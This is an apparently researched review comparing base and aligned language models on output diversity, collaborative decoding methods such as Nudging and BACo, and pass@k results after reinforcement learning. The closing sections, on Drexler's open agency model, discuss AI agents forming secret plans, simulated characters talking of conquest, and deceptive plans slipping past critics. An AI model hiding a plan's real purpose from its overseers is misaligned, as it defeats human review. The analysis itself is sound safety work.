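*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) measured how similar the two models are, using Llama 2. The aligned model wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable token, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. That leaves about eight tokens in every 100 that the base model would have been unlikely to write. Most of these were stylistic, such as the words that open an answer or link its parts. The models mostly agreed on the factual words.

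More recent studies report similar counts but treat the changed tokens as more important. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), instruction tuning on reasoning and mathematics left 78.9% of positions unchanged and moved 5.5% outside the base model's top three, while reinforcement learning changed fewer positions. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a base model given only the surface changes of alignment still trailed the aligned model on school mathematics and a truthfulness test. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the token counts suggested.

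These figures are also a limited measure of variety. The base model was continuing text that the aligned model had already started, which made agreement more likely. Comparing ranks also ignores the size of the probabilities. If both models rank "Yellowstone" first, but the base model gives it a 20% probability and the aligned model gives it 90%, the position counts as agreement even though the aligned model has lost most of its variety there.

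### Adding a few aligned words to a base model's text

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *Nudging* that the base model's uncertainty is a good predictor of where the two models will disagree. When the 70B Llama 2 base model gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the aligned version chose a different token more than 90% of the time. Positions with a top probability below 0.5 made up only 11% of the total, but they included over 80% of the positions where the aligned model chose a token outside the base model's top three.

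Their method, Nudging, uses this to make a large base model follow instructions without further training. The base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold γ, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. In one example, 43 students try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the question is how many didn't make the team. The Llama 2 base model alone answers 21. With Nudging, the aligned model opens with "Sure, I'd" and later inserts "So, let's", which leads the base model to work through the steps and reach 17.

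The table gives the average score on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge. The small aligned models had 7, 2 and 1 billion parameters.

| Large base model | Base model alone | Small aligned model alone | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most tests, the small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens. Running it alongside the 70B Llama model increased computation by about 15%. The two models can come from different developers. Gemma 2 27B, with help from the 7B Llama 2 chat model, solved 65.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 48.5% for the 70B Llama 2 chat model and 85.4% for Gemma's own aligned version.

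Some of the gain comes from the base model now answering the question. Fei and colleagues gave every model a plain instruction with no examples, which is a poor way to prompt a base model, so Gemma's score of 12.4 is probably due more to the prompt than to a lack of knowledge.

Nudging is evidence that the two models can take turns within a sentence, but it was not designed for variety. Fei and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling would help only partly, because the aligned model takes over wherever the base model is unsure. Some of those places are openings and linking words, which the aligned model handles better. Others are choices of destination, character or plot, where the aligned model will tend to pick the same option each time.

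### Guiding an aligned model with a base model

Peeperkorn and colleagues worked in the other direction, with the aligned model in charge. Their method, conformative decoding, computes both models' probabilities at every step and mixes them:

score(x) = γ ln p_aligned(x) + (1 − γ) ln p_base(x).

The system turns these scores back into probabilities and draws the next token. It considers only the tokens that survive top-p sampling under the aligned model, with p set to 0.95. (The formula gives the aligned model more weight as γ rises, while the accompanying text says that a higher γ increases diversity. All the experiments used γ = 0.5, so the contradiction doesn't affect the results.)

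Suppose the aligned model gives Yellowstone 90%, Acadia 6% and Marfa 1%, and the base model gives them 20%, 10% and 10%. Yellowstone and Acadia together pass the 95% threshold, so top-p sampling drops Marfa before the mixing. With γ = 0.5, the two remaining scores are proportional to √(0.90 × 0.20) = 0.424 and √(0.06 × 0.10) = 0.077. After rescaling, Acadia has a 15% chance, up from 6% with top-p sampling alone.

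Early trials that mixed before truncating gave more diversity, but often low-quality text. Truncating first was safer, which explains why the gains were modest. On the same story prompts that Peeperkorn and colleagues used to compare base and aligned models, the method significantly raised diversity within prompts for four of the five models and kept precision at least as high. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose wording became less varied. Peeperkorn and colleagues suggest that it had less to recover because alignment had reduced its diversity least. They used no human judges, since comparing whole sets of stories is tiring, and every story again began with 20 tokens by a human writer.

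Some evidence suggests that choosing one model for each word works better than blending the two models' probabilities. Fei and colleagues found that averaging the two models' top five probabilities scored 5 to 10 points below Nudging on average. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, blending the two models' next-token distributions produced none of the best trade-offs between diversity and quality. Neither group tested conformative decoding, which blends only within the aligned model's shortlist.

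### The rules of Base-Aligned Collaboration

Wang and colleagues' system, Base-Aligned Collaboration (BACo), reverses Nudging's rule and gives the base model control where it is uncertain. If c_t is the prompt plus everything written so far, the probability of the next token is

P(y_t | c_t) = w P_base(y_t | c_t) + (1 − w) P_aligned(y_t | c_t),

where w is either 0 or 1. This looks like a blend, but because w is never a fraction, one model always supplies the whole distribution. A component called the router sets w at each step, and Wang and colleagues tried several rules for it:

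- The probability rule (-P) picks the base model when its top token has a probability below a threshold γ.
- The entropy rule (-H) picks the base model when the entropy of its next-token probabilities is above γ. Entropy takes account of all the candidates, not only the top one.
- The punctuation rule (-PUNC) picks the aligned model when that model's top token is a punctuation mark or a formatting symbol such as a line break.
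- The function-word rule (-FC) picks the aligned model for words like "and" or "if", and leaves content words to the base model.

The first two rules depend on the idea that an uncertain base model has several plausible ways to continue. The other two leave grammar and layout to the aligned model. Wang and colleagues tested versions of the probability and entropy rules that measure the aligned model's uncertainty instead, but these worked less well because an aligned model is confident almost everywhere.

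Under -P, the threshold γ controls how much of the text each model writes. The aligned model writes everything at γ = 0, the base model writes nearly everything at γ = 1, and a user can choose any value in between. The best results came from -P-PUNC, which checks for punctuation first and uses the probability rule for everything else.

Three further rules apply to every router. The aligned model always writes the first token, because the opening strongly affects the rest of the text. The system can switch models only at the end of a word, since the two models may divide words into tokens differently. The text can end only when the aligned model's most probable next token is the end marker.

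### One sentence, word by word

The following trace uses -P-PUNC with γ = 0.5 on a request for a summer trip destination in the US. The probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Base model's top token | Aligned model's top token | Reason for the choice | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | I, 0.08 | Try, 0.50 | The aligned model always starts | Try |
| Try | the, 0.12 | Yellowstone, 0.85 | 0.12 is below 0.5, so the base model writes | Duluth |
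| Try Duluth | full stop, 0.35 | comma, 0.70 | Punctuation, so the aligned model writes | , |
| Try Duluth, | Minnesota, 0.72 | Minnesota, 0.97 | 0.72 is above 0.5, so the aligned model writes | Minnesota |
| Try Duluth, Minnesota | full stop, 0.40 | comma, 0.65 | Punctuation, so the aligned model writes | , |
| Try Duluth, Minnesota, | for, 0.30 | where, 0.60 | 0.30 is below 0.5, so the base model writes | for |
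| Try Duluth, Minnesota, for | the, 0.55 | the, 0.75 | 0.55 is above 0.5, so the aligned model writes | the |
| Try Duluth, Minnesota, for the | lake, 0.20 | scenery, 0.45 | 0.20 is below 0.5, so the base model writes | fog |
| Try Duluth, Minnesota, for the fog | full stop, 0.50 | full stop, 0.80 | Punctuation, so the aligned model writes | . |

The base model wrote three of the nine tokens, including the two that make the answer unusual. It sampled both from its own probabilities and neither was its top choice, so another run would probably name a different place. With γ = 0.1, the probability rule would have given all three tokens to the aligned model, and the second word would have been "Yellowstone" 85% of the time. Nudging with γ = 0.5 would also have let the aligned model choose the destination.

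The trace follows the paper's main text. An appendix defines -P-PUNC differently, with the base model writing whenever its next token is not punctuation. Under that definition the threshold would matter only at punctuation marks, which doesn't fit its role in controlling the switch between the two models.

Wang and colleagues print the models' answers to the request "Name one reputed job". Of the aligned model's ten answers, seven were data scientist and three were pilot. BACo's first ten answers named eight different jobs, including a policeman and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. Nearly all of them began "One reputed job is", because the aligned model controls the opening. The reported semantic entropy is 2.60 for BACo and 0.57 for the aligned model. Ten answers can reach at most 2.30 (ln 10), and the paper lists about twenty for BACo, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, although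 the difference is plain from the first ten. Two of the later answers are broken, and one of these is "Click here for more information".

### How much variety the switching adds

Wang and colleagues compared BACo with other methods on three collections of prompts. NoveltyBench has short requests with many valid answers, WildChat has real chatbot conversations, and Narrative-Discourse has stories to complete. They sampled ten answers per prompt, mostly from Llama 3 8B and its aligned version, and plotted each of 11 diversity measures against each of two quality measures, giving 22 charts. Each chart shows a curve for each method, made by varying the threshold for BACo and the temperature for a single model.

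They summarize the curves with two numbers. Coverage is the area under a method's curve after both axes are rescaled. Quality runs from 0 at the base model's level to 1 at the aligned model's, and diversity runs from 0 at the aligned model's level to 1 at the highest possible. A method with a rescaled diversity of 0.40 at every level of quality would have a Coverage of 0.40. Dominance is the share of the best trade-offs that a method achieves, where a trade-off is among the best if no other method beats it on both quality and diversity.

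| Prompts | Coverage, Nudging | Coverage, aligned model | Coverage, BACo | Dominance, aligned model | Dominance, BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.176 | 0.200 | 0.474 | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| WildChat | 0.408 | 0.165 | 0.463 | 44.1% | 38.0% |
| Narrative-Discourse | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.271 | 44.4% | 20.3% |
| Average | 0.261 | 0.186 | 0.403 | 39.0% | 32.7% |

BACo has the highest Coverage on all three, but on average the aligned model at varied temperatures achieves more of the best trade-offs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to word-based measures of diversity, which give high scores to the long, low-quality texts that an aligned model writes at high temperature. The averages support this explanation. The aligned model's Dominance is 49.0% against BACo's 24.9% on word-based measures, but 29.2% against 40.5% on measures of meaning.

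The explanation doesn't hold for stories, where the aligned model also leads on measures of meaning (41.2% against 24.2%) and even Nudging has higher Coverage than BACo (0.194 against 0.174). Wang and colleagues also report that BACo's stories vary more than the aligned model's in where the plot turns and how the emotional intensity rises and falls. These scores track timing and shape, so two stories with different characters and events but the same pacing would get similar scores.

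BACo's lead is also less consistent on the Olmo 2 models. On NoveltyBench, Nudging had higher Coverage than BACo (0.281 against 0.236), although BACo accounted for 44.0% of the best trade-offs and Nudging for 5.5%.

### What the choice of rule contributes

The results for different routers on NoveltyBench suggest that mixing the models matters more than the rule for mixing them.

| Router | Coverage, word-based measures | Coverage, measures of meaning | Dominance, all measures |
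|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and punctuation (-P-PUNC) | 0.495 | 0.452 | 31.0% |
| Entropy and punctuation (-H-PUNC) | 0.466 | 0.427 | 17.5% |
| Random choice | 0.493 | 0.409 | 21.7% |
| Probability and function words (-P-FC) | 0.435 | 0.406 | 17.6% |
| Probability only (-P) | 0.433 | 0.397 | 6.7% |
| Function words only (-FC) | 0.419 | 0.382 | 4.0% |
| Another model decides | 0.302 | 0.254 | 1.6% |

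Wang and colleagues treat the random router as a check and stress that it fails on semantic entropy. But averaged over all the measures of meaning, it beat both single rules. The aligned model alone has a Coverage of 0.128 on those measures, random switching raises it to 0.409, and the best rule adds only another 0.043. The random router may do well because it still uses the aligned model to write the opening and control endings, and switches only at word boundaries, which together prevent much of the nonsense.

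The judge router shows an aligned model the text so far and asks whether more than one next word would be valid. Its prompt includes worked examples, such as "Alice, Bob, and" in a story that must feature Alice, Bob and Mallory, where the next word is fixed, and "Lily was a shy and", where it is open. The judge did worst of all the routers despite extensive work on the prompt, and it used far more computation.

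As another control, Wang and colleagues tested whether any two models would work by pairing the aligned Llama 3 8B with an aligned 11B model from the Llama 3.2 family, using the same -P-PUNC rule. Coverage fell from 0.474 to 0.014, well below the 0.200 that the aligned 8B model reached through temperature alone. Switching between two narrow models therefore adds almost no variety, which is good evidence that the variety comes from the base model.

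On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BACo's solutions were more varied than the aligned model's at comparable accuracy. Wang and colleagues also report a pass@10 of 90%, but this is a lenient measure because ten independent attempts would reach it if each had only about a 21% chance of being right.

### Why people rated the answers so differently from the scoring model

Four computer science students compared BACo with the aligned model on 20 prompts from NoveltyBench and 20 from WildChat, with three answers per method. Wang and colleagues tuned both systems to get nearly the same score from an automatic quality model, 5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo.

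| | NoveltyBench, aligned | NoveltyBench, BACo | WildChat, aligned | WildChat, BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| More diverse set | 21.0% | 79.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| Most creative answer | 20.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

Wang and colleagues do not explain why the automatic scores were equal when the human ratings differed by 1.2 points, but their printed example suggests a cause. An elderly woman in Corfu asks for an email inviting her boyfriend to visit, and the aligned model wrote its three versions at a temperature of 1.45. At that setting, a token that was 1,000 times less likely than the top one becomes only about 117 times less likely. Two of the three emails begin well and then turn into strings of unrelated words. The students gave the aligned model's emails 4.5, 2.8 and 3.5, and BACo's 4.8, 4.3 and 4.3. The gibberish seems to have lowered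 the automatic scores less than the human ratings.

If that example is typical, the human evaluation compares BACo with an aligned model whose temperature was raised until its quality fell to BACo's level. This supports the claim that switching models is a better way to gain variety than raising the temperature. It doesn't show that people would prefer BACo's answers to those of an aligned model at its normal temperature, whose answers the scoring model rates higher.

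A related problem is that the diversity ratings could count poor quality as a lack of diversity, because students were instructed to choose the other set as more diverse if one had too much gibberish to judge. The sample is also small. If the 20 WildChat prompts are treated as the sample, BACo's 63.9% has a margin of error of up to 21 points, so that preference could be due to chance. The NoveltyBench result is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

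### Short endings, access and the missing draft

BACo tends to stop too early when the base model writes much of the text. In one example, a request for a joke produced only "Here's one for ya." The base model had written something the aligned model would not have, and the aligned model then predicted the end of the text. In another, Wang and colleagues asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The story was 150 tokens long at a threshold of γ = 0.1, 85 at 0.3, 59 at 0.6 and 45 at 0.9, where it stopped after three sentences.

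Wang and colleagues suggest detecting truncated answers by their length and generating them again. That would work for stories, but some complete answers are short, such as "One reputed job is a policeman". Wang and colleagues also see a benefit in early stopping, since it cuts off texts that would otherwise drift or repeat themselves.

The base model contributes most at the start of a text and less as the context grows and its predictions become more certain. This suits tasks in which the main idea comes early, such as naming a place or introducing a character. It works poorly for a list of ten suggestions, because the later items will come mostly from the aligned model. It may also help explain the weaker results on stories, whose endings are written long after the base model's influence has faded.

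BACo needs both models in memory. On one graphics processor, it took 22.9 seconds per answer and used 29.2 gigabytes, compared with 9.8 seconds and 15.1 gigabytes for the aligned model alone. If each draft takes as long as an aligned answer, a filter that keeps less than about 43% of its drafts would take longer than BACo per accepted text, even before counting the judge's work. Wang and colleagues expect better engineering to narrow the gap, since their prototype is not optimized for speed.

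Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The exception is a test with the 70B Llama 3.1 models on the questions from *Artificial Hivemind*. With quality matched to that of min-p, another sampling method, 15% of BACo's generations had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p sampling. The rest of BACo's generations were still fairly alike.

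The probability and entropy rules also need the base model's next-token probabilities at every step, which in practice requires its weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the punctuation and function-word rules need only the tokens, so they could work through a commercial service. The service would still have to offer the base model and let it continue a half-written text one word at a time. But most developers sell access only to aligned models.

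Token-level mixing also leaves no complete draft to inspect before the aligned model acts on it. With a filter, a researcher can compare the drafts that passed with those that failed, and with a rewriter, each draft with its rewrite. In token-level mixing, the two models' contributions depend on each other from the first word, so a researcher can't calculate an acceptance rate or count the ideas that survived. Any check, including the content filtering that Wang and colleagues recommend, has to work on the mixed text. A log could show that the base model supplied "Duluth", but not whether it would have done so without the aligned model's "Try" in front of it.

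## Drawing solutions and plans from a base model

Results on poems and training data are weak evidence about whether a base model is a good source of solutions. A poem or a practice exercise can be useful despite small flaws, and a few bad exercises do little harm in a set of a thousand, but a proof, a program or a plan for building a factory has to work. Unusual drafts of these are worth having only if some of them work and someone can find out which. Mathematics and programming give better evidence, because a computer can check thousands of answers to the same problem.

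### How the weaker model can win with more tries

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its score on a test is the average of this value over the problems. Suppose that on a test of ten problems, a trained model solves six of them on 90% of tries and never solves the other four, while its base model solves each of the ten on 5% of tries.

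| Tries per problem | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 18 | 60% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 60% | 99.4% |

The trained model is almost eleven times as likely to be right on one try, but the base model overtakes it at 18 tries. The trained model stops improving after the first few tries because it always fails the same four problems.

Researchers usually sample one set of n answers and use it to estimate pass@k for each value of k. If c of the n answers are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the pass@2 estimate is 50%.

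Pass@k assumes a perfect checker that picks out the correct answer. Someone with 100 answers and no way to tell which is correct does no better than someone with one. Checkers in mathematics also tend to check only the final answer, so lucky guesses count as correct. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of guessing the correct answer at least once.

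### Base models against versions trained on right answers

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In this training, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and an update makes the right ones more likely. Many researchers believed this training taught models new ways of reasoning.

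For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They compared each base model with a version that another group had trained on school and competition problems. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K to AIME. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and wrote between 128 and 1,024 answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.6.

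The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of the same problems and no others.

To rule out guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems.

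*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model. After training, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 sampled tries at each.

Yue and colleagues conclude that base models consistently outperform their reinforcement-learning (RL) trained versions at large k, but the results of another experiment in their paper are less one-sided. They trained the 7B Qwen base model with six RL algorithms and tested the resulting models on 821 held-out competition problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

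| | Held-out problems, 1 try | Held-out problems, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Six trained versions | 23.8–28.1% | 67.0–69.7% | 73.5–75.6% | 96.4–97.4% |

At 256 tries, all six trained versions beat the base model on MATH500, and three beat it on the held-out problems, though by 0.6 points at most. When Yue and colleagues ran one algorithm for three times as many steps, the trained model's one-try score on the held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, but its score at 256 tries fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

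Only their mathematics comparisons give evidence about base models in the sense used here. Their tests on programming and on questions about images compare the trained versions with aligned models, because open-source projects in those areas usually start reinforcement learning from a model that has already had instruction tuning.

### Retests in 2026

Pass@k curves can cross by chance. Estimates for neighboring values of k reuse the same answers, so an error in one carries over to the next. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) counts a crossing as supported only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some small k and significantly behind at some larger one. The table shows the trained model's lead in percentage points. Yang tested the first three pairs, which Yue and colleagues had also used, on 1,000 problems of mixed difficulty, and the other four on 1,060 new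 competition problems.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 try | Lead at 128 tries | Curves cross at | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.5 | −2.5 | 25 tries | Narrowly |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +14.3 | −1.7 | 34 tries | No |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +14.8 | −2.1 | 34 tries | No |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 22 tries | Yes |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 25 tries | Yes |
| AceReason 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | None | No |
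| Skywork 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 15 tries | No |

The 7B Qwen result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested. Yang points out that tests on 1,000 problems often miss small losses, and he did not retest Minerva, so his results don't refute Yue and colleagues. But the losses in his data are around two points, much less than the nine on Minerva. Training for the last four models also started from models that had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model's examples, so they are not evidence about raw base models.

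The length limit on answers can affect whether a starting model overtakes its trained version as the number of tries grows. Models trained with reinforcement learning often finish sooner than their starting models, and the checker counts an unfinished answer as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's starting model left 30.6% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, and it did not overtake DeepScaleR. With 32,000 tokens, the figures fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the starting model overtook DeepScaleR at 15 tries. The limit matters for raw base models because they often fail to stop on their own. The 1.5B Qwen2.5 base model failed to finish 78% of its answers, and its trained versions stayed ahead at every number of tries up to 128.

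Yang also trained his own versions of a 1.5B Qwen mathematics base model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 tries per problem. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model near 200 tries and stayed behind, while a version trained on example solutions stayed ahead throughout. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of tries. Therefore, only some kinds of training reduce coverage.

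The losses came from a small group of problems. Training improved the model's chances on hard problems on average, but it left the model almost unable to solve 2% to 3% of the problems it could sometimes solve before. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems it could no longer solve, the trained model usually gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

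Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting models, which had all learned to reason at length beforehand. In physics and mathematics, solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 points to the one-try score. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit and from being right more often on problems that the starting model could already solve. But eight tries are far too few to show what a model can do in several hundred.

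### Whether training can add solutions

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@k is weak evidence of whether a model has learned anything new. Training usually samples only about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's chance p of solving the problem in one attempt is roughly 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about one part in 700 trillion. More training on the problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions that the model already favors.

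They trained a 7B Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The newly solved problems don't prove new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight tries, its pass@256 on hard test sets rose above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a compatible recommendation to concentrate probability on easy problems and preserve randomness on borderline ones.

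Training can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces, so problems it never solves pose a further difficulty. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that adding easier versions of a task let a model learn harder versions that it could not solve at first. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming tasks on which the starting model had a pass@k of zero. The model first earned partial credit for each test its program passed, and later earned credit only for passing all of them. After that change, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose to nearly 100%.

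*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the reinforcement learning problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Standard mathematics does not meet the first condition, because web pretraining data contains so much of it.

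Longer training may also help, though the evidence is mixed. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it again. But in the runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, longer training lowered pass@256. ProRL, the best-known example of prolonged training, also scored below its starting model on new competition problems at large k.

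In some newer tasks, trained models still lead after many tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools over several steps. In one category of tasks, the trained model was behind the base model on one try (33.5% against 36.3%) but ahead at 64 tries (81% against 77%). In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27B model learned to write formal specifications, which state what a program must do in a form that a computer can check. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed to solve only one that the starting model did. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on examples, so the result does not show how a raw base model would do.

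A system for mathematics can use both models. In the ten-problem example, the trained model could make the first ten tries and leave the four problems it can't solve to the base model, which would solve nearly all of them in another 100 tries each. In real cases, such as those in Yang's table, the base model would probably recover only a few percent of problems. These tries are worthwhile if each extra solution is valuable and checking takes very little effort.

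A base model can do better than its usual single try even without a checker. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that draws answers in proportion to a power of the base model's probability, p^α. Its single-try accuracy matched that of a leading reinforcement-learning method, with no training and no outside signal. If α is 4, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as likely to be drawn. The method improves accuracy by favoring the base model's most probable answers, so it is a poor way to find unusual ones.

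### Searching over ideas for programs

The comparisons with reinforcement learning don't show how a base model does against an ordinary instruction-tuned assistant. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024), from Scale AI, compared the two at writing programs. It predates most reasoning models, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

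Wang, Cassano and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Given enough tries, all three base models matched or beat their instruction-tuned versions on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python exercises. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder, recent contest problems, only the DeepSeek base model did. The researchers attribute the base models' success with many tries to the greater diversity of their outputs, but they measured diversity only for aligned models.

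They also discarded any program that failed the few public tests that come with each problem. With this filter, a single program from a base model was almost always more likely to be correct than one from the instruction-tuned version. It is unclear from the paper whether the instruction-tuned versions had the same filter, which could reverse the comparison. Suppose 20% of a base model's programs and 40% of an instruction-tuned model's are right, and the public tests catch 90% of wrong programs. After filtering, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%, of the base model's remaining programs are right, compared with 40% of the instruction-tuned model's unfiltered programs. But filtering the instruction-tuned model's programs as well raises its share to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.06), or 87%.

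The paper's main contribution is PlanSearch, a method that looks for different ideas before writing any code. It prompts a model for three to six observations about the problem and forms every combination of up to two of them. For each combination, it prompts for further observations that build on those, and combines these in the same way. The model turns each resulting combination into a solution in plain English, then writes a second solution assuming the first is wrong. It then translates each solution into pseudocode and then Python.

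On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% of problems on one try, 55.6% within 200 ordinary tries and 77.0% within 200 tries with PlanSearch. OpenAI's o1-mini, which already reasons at length before it answers, gained almost nothing from PlanSearch (90.8% to 91.3%). PlanSearch used about six times as many tokens per program as ordinary sampling, and it did better only with about 10,000 or more tokens per problem.

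Wang, Cassano and colleagues report that the gain from extra tries correlates closely with the diversity of a method's ideas. They measured diversity as the share of program pairs that another model judged to be different in approach. (The paper also describes the score as the chance that two programs are similar, which is the reverse of its formula.) They measured the gain as the improvement from one try to 200, relative to the one-try score. This may explain part of the correlation, because PlanSearch often lowers the one-try score, which makes the relative gain larger.

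Two smaller experiments are more relevant to combining models. GPT-4o mini solved many more problems when given a ten-token summary of a correct solution. It also wrote 25 programs for each of 375 solution sketches, and for most sketches either nearly all of the programs worked or nearly none did. The difficult part was finding the right idea, which a competent model could usually turn into a working program.

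This supports having a base model propose ideas and an aligned model write the code. But PlanSearch ran only on aligned models, and no experiment in this work had an aligned model implement a base model's ideas. With the right prompts, an aligned model produced enough variety to raise scores by 20 points.

### Proposing, judging and acting as separate jobs

For larger tasks, such as developing a drug, a system needs a plan before it can act. In a 2023 essay, Eric Drexler contrasts what he calls the open agency model with the usual picture in AI safety of a single powerful agent that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out to reach its own goals.

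In the open agency model, people state a goal in a prompt and several generative models write many different plans for reaching it. Other models criticize and compare these and help people choose, and the system discards most of the plans. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions.

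Drexler uses travel as an everyday example, where the only action is making reservations. Such a system might collect 50 proposals for a summer trip and have one model check the prices and another check the opening dates. The traveler would choose among the proposals that passed, and an agent with a spending limit would book the trip only after that choice.

He does not say that a base model should do any of the jobs he describes, and he even suggests that preference training could fit models to their roles. But a base model has three features that suit it to proposing.

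- It has no standing goal. It continues whatever text it gets, so a different prompt produces plans for a different purpose. An agent with its own goals might resist such a change.
- Its drafts are independent. Each one starts from the same prompt and the model has no memory of the others, so it can't coordinate them or steer the final choice.
- It carries nothing out. A bad plan is only text until a critic approves it and another system acts on it.

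Independence is the weakest of these advantages, because separate drafts can share a mistake. If each of five plans has a 30% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, all five fail only about 0.2% of the time. But if the 30% is the chance that a belief they all took from the training data is false, they all fail 30% of the time. The critics may share the belief too, particularly if they come from the same base model.

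The main objection, which Drexler raises himself in a footnote, is that a model with no goals of its own can still imitate people who have them. He accepts that pure language models can simulate many kinds of characters that act as agents, and notes that such characters have threatened perceived enemies and talked of conquering the world. A base model continuing a document by a ruthless executive will write the plan that executive would write, including any attempt to hide the plan's real purpose. Because the model has no standing goal, the same hidden aim is less likely to run through every draft, but any single draft may still be deceptive.

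Drexler answers that the structure limits the damage. The plan has to be in words that critics can read, critics have good reason to reject a poorly explained plan, and the agents that act have narrow tasks. This protects better against a crude threat than against a plausible plan with one harmful step. It also relies on the critics to catch deception, since a system that rewards persuasive plans will select deceptive ones if they are more persuasive.

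### When the fault shows only later

Wang, Cassano and colleagues explain that programming suits this kind of search because running a program against tests shows whether it works, while in a field such as poetry it is hard to choose the best output. But tests can miss errors, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add more of them because the original collections had too few to catch many wrong programs. Most plans are much harder to check. A flaw in a factory's design may show up only after construction, and a drug's side effects may appear years after the first trials.

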